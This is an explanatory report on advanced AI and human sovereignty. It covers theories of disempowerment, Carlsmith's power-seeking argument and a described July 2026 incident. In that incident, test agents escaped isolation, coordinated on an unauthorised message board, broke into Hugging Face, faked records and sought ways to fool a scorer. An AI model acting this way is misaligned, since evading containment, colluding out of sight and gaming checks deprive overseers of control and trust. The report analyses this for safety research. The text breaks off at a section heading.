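# Human sovereignty and loss of human control over society as a reason for concern about advanced AI

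## What it means for AI to threaten human sovereignty

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent AI and think that in many cases it should. It also reported that executives at rival companies were objecting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that people should never "surrender human free will" to AI, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

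Human sovereignty means that humans hold the final say, in practice and not only on paper, over how their societies are run. The debate is about what would happen to it once there was superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Warnings about advanced AI often concern deaths from an engineered pandemic, a war, or a machine that wipes people out. Loss of sovereignty is a different worry, because people might live on, perhaps in comfort, while somebody or something else decided which laws they live under and where the money goes. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still be troubled by that.

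### Sovereignty in political theory

Political theorists have used the word "sovereignty" in conflicting ways for centuries. Its core meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty*, is supreme authority within a territory. Historical versions differ over who holds that authority, how absolute it is, and whether they stress supremacy at home or independence from outsiders. According to Ford (1998), in *Sovereignty*, theorists traditionally held that a sovereign's authority must be absolute, indivisible and perpetual (not merely lent for a time). Ford adds that critics have attacked all of these conditions, partly because real states seldom meet them. The condition that authority not be merely lent still matters for AI, because a people that gives a machine a job gives up some labour but keeps its sovereignty if it can end the arrangement when it likes, whereas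 a people that cannot end it has done more than delegate.

Authority also differs from power. Philpott, in *The Oxford Handbook of the History of Political Philosophy*, uses Robert Paul Wolff's definition of authority as "the right to command and correlatively, the right to be obeyed", which makes sovereignty a matter of right. But a king who signs whatever his ministers put in front of him has legal authority without actual power. AI could make this gap wide. A parliament might keep all its constitutional powers and still have no workable alternative to following its AI advisers' recommendations. That parliament would still be sovereign under a definition based on right alone, which is why the definition of human sovereignty above includes the words "in practice".

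Rousseau and Austin, as Ford notes, placed sovereignty in the people, to whom the officials of more democratic institutions ultimately answer. "Human sovereignty" is a looser term because it doesn't specify which humans hold authority. A world under one human dictator would be under human rule, though its people would hardly govern themselves. Writers on AI disagree about whether such a world would have lost any human sovereignty.

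### Distinctions that the debate often blurs

Controlling an AI system is different from controlling society. A company controls a system if it can direct it, correct it and shut it down. It could lose control of a system inside a sealed test environment without any change in who governs the country. More worryingly, most people could lose their influence over society even if every AI system in the world obeyed its owner, because the owners were few or because each owner found it sensible to leave more and more decisions to the machine. Improving alignment (the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend) helps with control of systems but does not settle whose intentions count. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers often treat losing control of AI as if it led straight to losing the ability to shape the world,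 without explaining how.

Human sovereignty is also easily confused with national "sovereign AI", the phrase governments use for having their own chips, data centres, models and data, which no foreign company or state can cut off. The Korea Times' *AI supremacy* (2026), an opinion column, discusses both. It counts semiconductor supply chains and computing capacity as strategic assets in a struggle over "AI sovereignty", and it also asks whether people will govern algorithms or algorithms will govern people. A country can have either kind of sovereignty without the other. It could own every chip in its data centres and let the software running on them make its laws, or it could rent all its AI from abroad and keep its political decisions in human hands, though it would then depend on its supplier much as small countries already depend on large ones. The two are linked in the extreme case where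 humanity as a whole loses control to AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns against building AI that matches humans across the board, points out in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* that the United States government would then lose control of the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party would lose control of China.

Rule by some humans also differs from rule by people in general. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* describes authority passing "from citizens to machines, and from public debate to private hands". The first shift leaves humans as a species with less authority, while the second is a concentration of power, in which a small group of humans uses AI to gain power over everyone else. A remedy for one may do nothing for the other, or make it worse. For example, giving a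 few trusted officials control of an off switch would protect against runaway machines, but it would also give those officials enormous power.

Humanity could permanently lose control of its future without going extinct. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes: extinction, in which every human dies; irreversible collapse, in which humans may survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation; and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of restoring it, though people may remain alive and prosperous. Each needs its own evidence. Anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction must explain why people scattered across the planet, in very different circumstances, would all fail to survive. The case for permanent disempowerment doesn't require this, but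 it does require an explanation of why a living and perhaps wealthy population could never regain its influence. Demonstrating that AI has impressive capabilities is not enough to establish either conclusion.

### How the worry has been put

The idea that machines could take control from humans predates computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, "Darwin among the Machines", that machines were developing faster than people and would eventually hold supremacy over them. He expected this to happen through growing dependence rather than battle, since people were already spending their lives tending machines. He supposed that machines would look after humans well, as people look after horses and dogs. Elon Musk, Mills reports, has recently made the same comparison with Labradors. Butler called for the destruction of every machine, and added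 that if people found this impossible, it would prove that their servitude had already begun.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, took up the idea in a 1951 talk. He said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he concluded, in a行 passage that Aguirre quotes, and he referred his audience to Butler for a picture of how this might look. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, made the worry more practical in a 1960 article. He argued that machines can act so fast that human correction may come too late, so people should make sure that the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want.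 The three writers disagreed about the mechanism, as Butler feared human dependence on machines, Turing feared their superior ability, and Wiener feared their speed.

Present-day authors disagree about what exactly humans would lose. The general term is disempowerment, which means that people lose some or all of their ability to influence outcomes that matter to them, temporarily or permanently. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales, divides disempowerment into three categories. The paper is about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, but its categories are useful well beyond that case.

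- *Domination* is illegitimate power over someone. One agent has power over another if it can get the other to do what they otherwise would not do. That alone is no injury. A good basketball coach has such power over the team, with the players' consent and for their benefit. It becomes domination when it is illegitimate, and Bales thinks that legitimacy plausibly depends on whether the power answers to the interests of those under it.
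- *Incapacitation* is the loss of power to do things, in particular the things that make up a decent life: getting food and shelter, forming friendships, finding something worth doing.
- *Disenfranchisement* is the loss, by humanity as a species, of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

The forms can occur separately. Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth's resources and running a flourishing society there, while AI systems fill the rest of the galaxy with their own civilisation. Humans in this scenario have no say over nearly all of what happens from then on. Bales leaves somewhat open whether this counts as "disempowerment", because the answer depends partly on how bad one thinks it is.

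Disenfranchisement is the closest of the three to a loss of human sovereignty, but the two differ greatly because Bales counts the whims of a single human dictator as human influence. As long as some human plays the central role, humanity is not disenfranchised in his sense, even if everyone else has no voice. This definition makes sense for a paper about AI seizing power, but it leaves out rule by a human dictator, which also matters to anyone who cares about citizens governing themselves.

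Bales also identifies a flaw in the argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it. The argument assumes that one party's gain in power is another's loss. This is true of power over others, since dominating requires someone to be dominated, but not of the power to do things. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich and gives everybody else a longer life in which to act. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power concern the power to do things, such as money, energy and technology, which would help with almost any goal. Concluding that humans would be disempowered requires a further assumption, for instance that the systems' goals would stretch over such vast scales of space and time that no quantity of resources would be enough. Bales calls the existing arguments for such assumptions speculative.

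Chin and colleagues start from the human side, defining control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook. An agent in control must be able to choose and change its goals. It also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with obstacles, and goals compatible with those of the parts of the system through which it acts. A failure in any of these is a loss of control, and enough disruption can cause one even if no machine gains the control that people lose. They conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose some degree of control, and that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time.

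Loss of control usually has a narrower meaning, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. This usage concerns the systems, and Chin and colleagues attribute it to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Chin and colleagues' own definition concerns whether people can achieve and change their goals, which is closer to what people care about. But it is broad, since a drought or a bank run would also stop people from achieving their goals, and a drought doesn't seize power from anyone. The requirement that people can change their goals matters most for sovereignty. If an AI fulfilled a population's every present wish, but people could no longer decide to want something else for their society, they would have lost control under this definition, however contented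 they were.

Aguirre describes the threat as the end of a human-run world. He is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that is highly autonomous, very general and at least as capable as humans. People might give such systems control of society, or the systems might take it, and he expects some mixture of the two. Chief executives and generals would rely on AI because their rivals did, until their only part in a decision was clicking to approve it. He grants that a world full of powerful AI outside human control might be a good one for people to live in, but it would not be theirs. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, an essay published in *Time* on 1 December, Will Marshall (2026) likewise writes that the world is nearing a point at which key decisions across global society could pass from humans to machines. Such a transfer would not require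 AI to rebel or anyone to die.

### The argument in four premises

The following is a fair reconstruction of the argument that people worried about human sovereignty tend to rely on, though none of these authors puts it quite this way.

1. AI will be able to do the work by which humans now direct society, such as planning, judging, negotiating, administering and commanding.
2. That work will pass to AI systems, or to the few people who command them.
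3. Most humans could not then take it back.
4. This would be a grave loss even if nobody died.

The claim about ability is disputed. Bales cites Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that artificial general intelligence is impossible, and he replies that nobody understands general intelligence well enough to be confident either way. He was writing before the advances of 2026. Mills reports that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have since convinced people in the industry that superintelligence is imminent. Their conviction is only limited evidence, because they have money and reputations at stake and because skill at proving theorems may not carry over to tasks like negotiating a budget. But even without superintelligence, the claim holds if AI is good and cheap enough for the people now in charge to prefer it to human staff.

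The argument depends more on the premise that handing work to AI also hands over authority. Amodei denies that it must. In his November reply, quoted at length in thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, he distinguishes AI governing people, which he calls a terrible idea, from AI driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software, about which his view is mixed. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They are all right that doing a job is different from having the final say over it, but people need knowledge to use that final say well. A minister can always refuse her department's advice, but she can only do so sensibly if somebody outside the department can tell her what is wrong with it. If AI systems do all the analysis,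 there may be no such person. The premise is therefore strongest for decisions that humans can no longer check, and weak for a task like driving, where anybody can see whether the car arrived.

Aguirre gives two reasons to doubt that people could take power back from AI. First, they would depend on AI systems that run most things, so turning these off would be no easier than turning off the internet or the oil industry. Second, a superintelligence would be far more capable than the person commanding it. He writes that this person would be like a fern controlling General Motors, even if the company's bylaws put the fern's wishes first. The comparison rests on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics. Roughly stated, a controller needs as many possible responses as the thing it controls has ways of varying. Aguirre thinks that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence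 "approaches a mathematical fact", though he concedes in a note that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics.

Perhaps people could govern powerful AI through other AI. Presidents already direct states too complicated for any one person to understand, and they do it through organisations whose aims fit their own well enough, which is the last of Chin and colleagues' conditions for control. Aguirre doubts that this would work with AI. In his analogy, a fern charms a first-grader into looking after it, the first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but what the company finally does for the fern depends on how much its leaders happen to care about ferns. The analogy assumes that concern for the fern won't survive every step, which is the point in dispute. Bales is less pessimistic,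 because if no single AI system has a decisive advantage, humans might use the systems they still control and ally with some AI systems against others. Nobody has shown which of these views is right, and this forecast seems the least certain of the three.

The last premise is a value judgement, so no forecast can settle it. Someone who accepts the other three premises but rejects this one may welcome a handover, in which humans deliberately give AI systems lasting authority over society. One reason to accept the premise is Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that a person is unfree whenever someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. Bales qualifies the premise by distinguishing a democracy's loss of control over a society from a cruel dictator's. The loss must therefore be grave for a reason connected to self-rule, not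 just because humans used to be in charge.

### The objection that humanity never had control

Chin and colleagues mention critics who reject the whole discussion, arguing that people cannot lose control they never had. The objection has some merit. Humanity does not collectively decide the price of wheat or the outcome of wars. Most people in history lived under rulers they did not choose, and even the rulers often failed to get what they wanted. Aguirre's own comparison with capitalism can also support the critics, because if nobody can turn capitalism off, it is fair to ask what AI would add.

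Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, answered the objection in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026, which he later adapted for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. (The lecture mainly argued against what he calls a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that humans will forfeit their leading place.) Ball concedes that the world is radically decentralised and that no "we" decides what to do. But he argues that humans collectively have primacy, which they could lose, even though they have never had top-down control. No other species seriously competes with them for control over resources, and what happens on Earth results mostly from what humans do, even when no human planned it.

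The distinction also answers the point about capitalism. Nobody steers a market, but it moves because people buy, sell, strike and vote, and laws made by humans have changed it many times. If AI systems came to make most of those choices, the market might look as ungoverned as before even though human decisions no longer drove it. Chin and colleagues give another reason to resist the objection. They argue that control is a matter of degree and varies by level and by whose control is in question, so a town may have real control over its schools and none over the world economy. People can therefore lose the control they have even if it was never complete.

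Ball's answer is limited, though, because humans could keep their primacy as a species under the rule of a tiny human clique. A peasant under an absolute monarch belonged to the leading species on Earth but had no say in government. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, a critical report of the lecture, agrees that humans should keep their primacy but charges that the restrictions Ball favours would leave AI in the hands of a select few companies. Whether or not that is fair to Ball's proposals, a defence of human primacy is not by itself a defence of self-government.

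### Four questions to ask of any case

The word "control" is so broad that two people can use it about the same event and mean different losses. Four questions help to distinguish these losses. The set of questions is original to this report.

- Who makes the decisions that bind society?
- Can humans overrule those decisions in practice?
- Can humans take the power back later?
- How many humans share in it?

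A dictator might control a country with an AI police force. A human would still make the binding decisions, so this would not be disenfranchisement in Bales's sense, and a human could still overrule the machines, so humans would keep primacy in Ball's sense. But no one else would share power, and the rest of the population might never get it back if the police force needed no human officers who could refuse an order.

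Suppose a country lets an AI system run its administration and make most of the decisions, under a law that allows voters to dismiss the system every year. Legally, every adult shares in the power to end the arrangement. After twenty years, whether they could still use that power would depend on things the law does not mention, such as whether anyone still knows how to run a tax office and whether voters can learn how well the system is doing from any source other than the system itself.

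## AI systems taking power: the argument and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The AI systems in both of those imagined countries do what somebody told them to do. In a takeover, AI systems instead seize power against human wishes, and people lose the final say. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote a much-discussed version of the argument for worrying about this while working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) splits the argument into six premises and assigns a probability to each, which makes it fairly easy to see which premises somebody who rejects the conclusion disagrees with.

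### Why capable systems might seek power

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also understand the world well enough to predict what would happen if they gained or lost power over people. Such a system could be well short of superintelligent, since it needn't outperform humans at everything. Carlsmith expects companies and governments to want these systems because so much valuable work consists of pursuing an objective through many steps, though he acknowledges that collections of narrow tools might do the same work.

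Power here means whatever helps with a wide range of objectives, such as money, computing capacity, information and influence over people. Staying switched on helps too. A system that plans well is therefore likely to find that gaining power serves its objective, almost whatever that objective is. Carlsmith calls this hypothesis instrumental convergence. It doesn't require the system to hate humans or enjoy ruling them.

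He illustrates the difference between ordinary malfunction and power-seeking with an AI system that runs an electrical grid. During certain storms, it sends electricity to one town and leaves another dark, which its designers never intended. That could do a lot of harm, but it doesn't threaten humanity's future. It would be much more worrying if the system hacked into other computers to improve its planning, or resisted engineers' attempts to take it off the grid.

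A game of hide-and-seek provided some early evidence for instrumental convergence. OpenAI trained two teams of simple AI agents to play it in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to control the objects, and the hiders locked away ramps they had no direct use for so that the seekers couldn't use them. Carlsmith gives this limited weight because the world was very simple and nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour.

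One objection is that plenty of intelligent people have no interest in power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how easy power is to get. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. Another objection, which he associates with Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun among others, is that human ambition comes from evolution and machines didn't evolve. But his argument doesn't assume that machines resemble humans, because it relies on power being useful.

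Carlsmith takes a stronger version of this objection more seriously. Evolution often favoured power-seeking, but developers will be training against it, and they might produce systems that never consider seeking power, much as most people never consider murder. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but delicate, because the system would have to keep ignoring plans that it understands enough about the world to see are useful. He says this is one of the parts of the argument where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. Bales, whose three forms of disempowerment appeared earlier, guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

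### Why training might not prevent it

Developers train a modern AI system by searching for one that scores well on some measure of behaviour, rather than by writing its goals line by line. They have only a limited view of what produces that behaviour, and systems with different goals can get the same score. If developers penalise a system whenever they catch it lying, they may end up with one that doesn't lie or one that tells only lies they wouldn't catch, and the two will look alike until the second has a chance to lie undetected.

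An AI system with long-term goals and a good understanding of its situation would have a reason to behave well in tests, since good behaviour gets it deployed. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of safety for a very capable system than for a less capable one, which limits how much more testing can help.

METR, a research organisation that studies the abilities and behaviour of AI systems, has collected 44 cases in which agents built by the leading AI companies went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These cases are good evidence that training does not reliably prevent such behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the agents have long-term goals, because an agent that fakes a result may be aiming only to produce that result.

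### How a failure could spread to a whole society

Carlsmith imagines that people could use very clever chimpanzees to design vaccines and devise winning election strategies, but that the chimpanzees would seize power for themselves in some circumstances. Cautious people might leave them alone, but they would feel pressure to use them too once others did and began winning elections and contracts. He thinks something similar could happen with AI, even if its users suspected it was unsafe.

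Trying to gain power is a long way from succeeding. A laboratory that notices an AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the system down, but it would have far more trouble with one that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Carlsmith adds that humans could lose power without any single AI system winning it. Many systems could compete with one another for resources while humans were no longer in the competition, just as chimpanzees have no say in what happens to their forests even though no single human rules them.

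He expects smaller failures, which he calls warning shots, to come first. These could provoke a serious response, just as nuclear accidents turned several countries against nuclear power. He also gives reasons why they might not be enough. Engineers may fix the behaviour they saw and miss its cause. More capable systems may get better at predicting which attempts people would detect, so the warnings would stop but the problem would remain. Somebody may also continue despite the warnings. He notes that the world has still not solved climate change, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

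### Carlsmith's numbers

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column gives the running product, which shrinks with each premise.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power once in use than ones that would but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
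| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Both figures are imprecise. When he put low and high values into the same calculation, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Long chains of premises are also known to bias the total downward, because people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises and again got about 5%, although he concedes that by then he was used to that answer. The calculation also leaves out catastrophes that don't fit the premises, and including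 them would raise the estimate.

The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because it dates from when GPT-3 was a leading language model. Someone who now treats the first two premises as certain and leaves the others unchanged gets about 10%. The main disagreement is over the remaining premises, especially how hard it is to train systems that won't seek power and how well society would respond when some did.

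The last premise, the one about sovereignty, counts the loss of power as a catastrophe in itself, whether or not anybody dies. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) likewise lists permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims. Carlsmith gives this premise a 95% probability, so it hardly affects his overall estimate, and he says he hasn't thought about it very much.

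By an existential catastrophe he means a drastic fall in the value of the futures that civilisation could realistically reach. He gives the 95% because he doubts that AI systems with unintended goals would create a good one. This isn't quite an argument that people are entitled to govern themselves. He denies that humans have "some deep right to power" over the AI systems they build, and thinks sharing power with AI might even turn out to be right, as long as people chose it knowingly. Someone who expects intelligent machines to discover and follow the true morality could therefore put the last figure far below 95%, while someone who values self-rule for its own sake would keep it high even if the machines treated people well.

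Bales's work bears on the premise before it, which requires nearly all of humanity to lose power for good. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would need extremely strong AI. Weaker AI could still take away a good deal of humanity's sovereignty without causing the catastrophe in Carlsmith's table. If AI systems were numerous, highly capable and in control of important military and economic systems, they could hold unchecked power over people. On the non-domination view, those people would be unfree even if the systems never used that power. Carlsmith describes another partial loss, in which people can remove a hostile AI system only by doing something drastic like shutting down the internet, and so end up sharing power with it. He doubts that this arrangement would last.

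### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of AI agents did several things Carlsmith had listed five years earlier as examples of power-seeking. They got out of a contained environment, broke into other computers, coordinated without permission and tampered with records of their own actions.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models find and exploit security flaws. The company had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The test involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each a separate copy of a model with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another.

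In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the start of the incident to 8 July, when agents reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers worldwide. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, cut off the attackers and, on 16 July, announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company had logged more than 17,000 events and told the police.

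OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents first reached the internet and six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Its staff connected the alarm to the attack the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had collected. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that when OpenAI asked for credentials to be revoked, it learned that they already had been. The company publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and every model derived from it.

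According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several earlier warning signs and failed to act on others. Agents had started leaving one another messages in May, and an internal team saw an agent doing so later that month. A security alert on 27 June led responders to the same test, but the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. After a worse episode in early July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and blocked the routes it knew about. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and a day later agents had found a new way to communicate. Blocking the known routes looks a lot like the patch that Carlsmith warned about, which addresses the behaviour people have seen but not its cause. OpenAI also discloses that the research model had been in training during the weeks when agents could pass messages and reach the internet,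 so training may have strengthened the habits that caused the trouble.

### What the agents were after

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

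METR thinks the agents went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for a way to fool the scorer. Nobody at OpenAI had switched on any check of how answers were produced, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they had.

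Hugging Face had interpreted the agents' motive slightly differently, though in both accounts they were trying to get a good score. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's interpretation probably deserves more weight, since its investigators saw the agents' reasoning and Hugging Face had seen only their actions.

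More worryingly, METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment, but joined in anyway to help their "peers". Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances so that the group could learn something. About 7% of the records METR examined contained faked entries, although the ones it noticed were small trials. The agents' stated purpose was always to deceive the scorer, not the humans.

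METR acknowledges several limits to this work. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable. They couldn't run the research model themselves. The agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is unfortunate because that is what people worried about takeover would most like to know.

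The incident is better evidence for instrumental convergence than hide-and-seek was. The agents gathered passwords and gained control of other people's computers because this helped them do something else, though nobody had asked them to. Bales questions whether separate AI systems could cooperate well enough to seize power together. These agents did cooperate to some extent, but they also quarrelled, duplicated one another's work and never found the general method of cheating they were looking for. The incident provides very little evidence of long-term goals, which the argument also needs. Activity on the message board fell sharply after a large batch of agents reached the end of their runs on 12 July.

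### Control of the systems and control of society

OpenAI lost control of its AI systems in July and then got it back. The narrower definition of loss of control requires that there be no clear way to regain it. The incident doesn't meet that definition, because OpenAI could shut the agents down as soon as it understood what they were doing.

Humans kept control of society during the attack: they still made every decision that binds it, and the agents gained no control over laws, budgets or public offices. Humans could overrule the agents in practice, although for several days the people who could do so didn't know they needed to. People also replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the damaged systems, which took back what the agents had gained.

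The incident didn't change the number of people who share in power either, but it did show a problem with how few people control AI. A few employees of one company decided to run the tests, to let them continue after the June alert and to restart them in July. Another company bore the risk and had no say. That problem would exist even if the agents had done exactly as they were told.

Several things would have to be different for humans to lose control of society in a similar event. The agents would need goals that outlasted their tasks. They would have to survive a shutdown, for instance by running on computers that their developer didn't know about, whereas the agents in this attack depended on machines that OpenAI could turn off. They would also need control over something that people can't do without, such as payments, electricity or weapons, because access to private code and datasets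 isn't enough to govern a country.

For AI systems to take power, defenders would also have to fail. Hugging Face caught the intrusion partly by using AI to sift its security data, which suggests that defenders will have capable AI too. But commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't tell a victim from a hacker, so the company had to use an open model on its own computers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share security tools, but describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort.

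Human control depends as much on people's willingness to switch off an AI system as on their ability to do so. OpenAI could switch off its research model with little disruption to anyone else because only a few of its own staff used it. If hospitals, banks and ministries had relied on that model, the decision of 25 July would have been much harder.

### The case that ordinary controls are enough

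The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind the takeover argument. Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes them as saying that utopian and dystopian forecasts both tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species". In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) instead compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call normal even though both changed the world enormously.

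Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a technology, turning it into a useful product and getting society to adopt it, according to Jotwell, a journal of scholarly reviews. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is a product, and adoption comes when law firms use the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most progress in generative AI so far has been invention, and that wide adoption is still distant. If they are right, society has longer to notice and correct failures than the takeover argument tends to suggest.

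Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic claim is that intelligence isn't power. Humans rule the planet because of their tools, they argue, not their raw brainpower, so a machine could be very clever and still have little power over anyone. They would therefore control AI by limiting what it can do in the world, using methods engineers already use, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its job requires. They also warn against trying to keep advanced AI in a few trusted hands, because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

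Other sceptics object to how people talk about the subject. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that forecasters write as if AI would simply dissolve human institutions. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from systems that already control people. Both criticisms may be fair to some forecasters, but neither shows whether an AI system could seize power.

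Carlsmith's argument partly withstands the claim that intelligence isn't power, because he had already accepted much of that claim. He defines dangerous systems by their performance at tasks that bring power, and he emphasises that seeking power is very different from getting it. He also notes that AI systems can use technology and form groups, just as humans do. The agents in the July attack built tools, shared them and divided up the work. If human power comes from tools and cooperation, this behaviour should worry Narayanan and Kapoor more than a high score on an intelligence test would.

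Critics have also objected to the word "normal". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that some of the essay's policies may be correct, but objects to the inference that AI is like earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually. oliviahelens also calls it deeply wrong to think that controlling AI needs no technical breakthroughs. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people moved to mental work when machines replaced physical work, and asks what they would move to if machines replaced mental work too.

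The July attack provides some evidence for each side. Ordinary monitoring detected the agents in June, but people misjudged what it showed. Ordinary security work at Hugging Face then ended the intrusion, and most of what OpenAI has promised since, such as tighter network access, better alerts and a faster response, would fit on Narayanan and Kapoor's list. Stopping these agents didn't require a breakthrough in alignment, so Narayanan and Kapoor's view holds up well for systems at this level, provided that people apply the controls and act on the alarms.

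It is harder to be confident that people will keep giving AI systems only the access they need. A system with less access can do less, so a company that restricts its systems tightly may lose business to one that doesn't.

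## Losing influence through competition: the gradual disempowerment argument

In the gradual disempowerment argument, a similar pressure leads humans to lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system ever lies, breaks out or disobeys. Each replacement makes sense to the person who orders it. Nobody seizes power, and the process also differs from a deliberate handover because nobody decides to give power away.

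*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) gave the argument its name and its fullest statement. A later version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared the same year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper makes six claims.

1. Large systems such as governments and economies serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
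2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways: by deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and by supplying the work and thought that the systems run on.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
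5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them drift far enough, humans end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

The first claim is more modest than it sounds, because it doesn't assume that today's institutions are just. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a self-described newcomer to the field, argues that even this claim is too generous. It cites the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who studied 1,779 American policy issues from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that citizens generally lost when most of them disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. If so, ordinary Americans have less influence to lose than the argument assumes. They may still have some, because even a government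 that ignores their opinions needs them to work and pay tax.

### Why institutions serve people now

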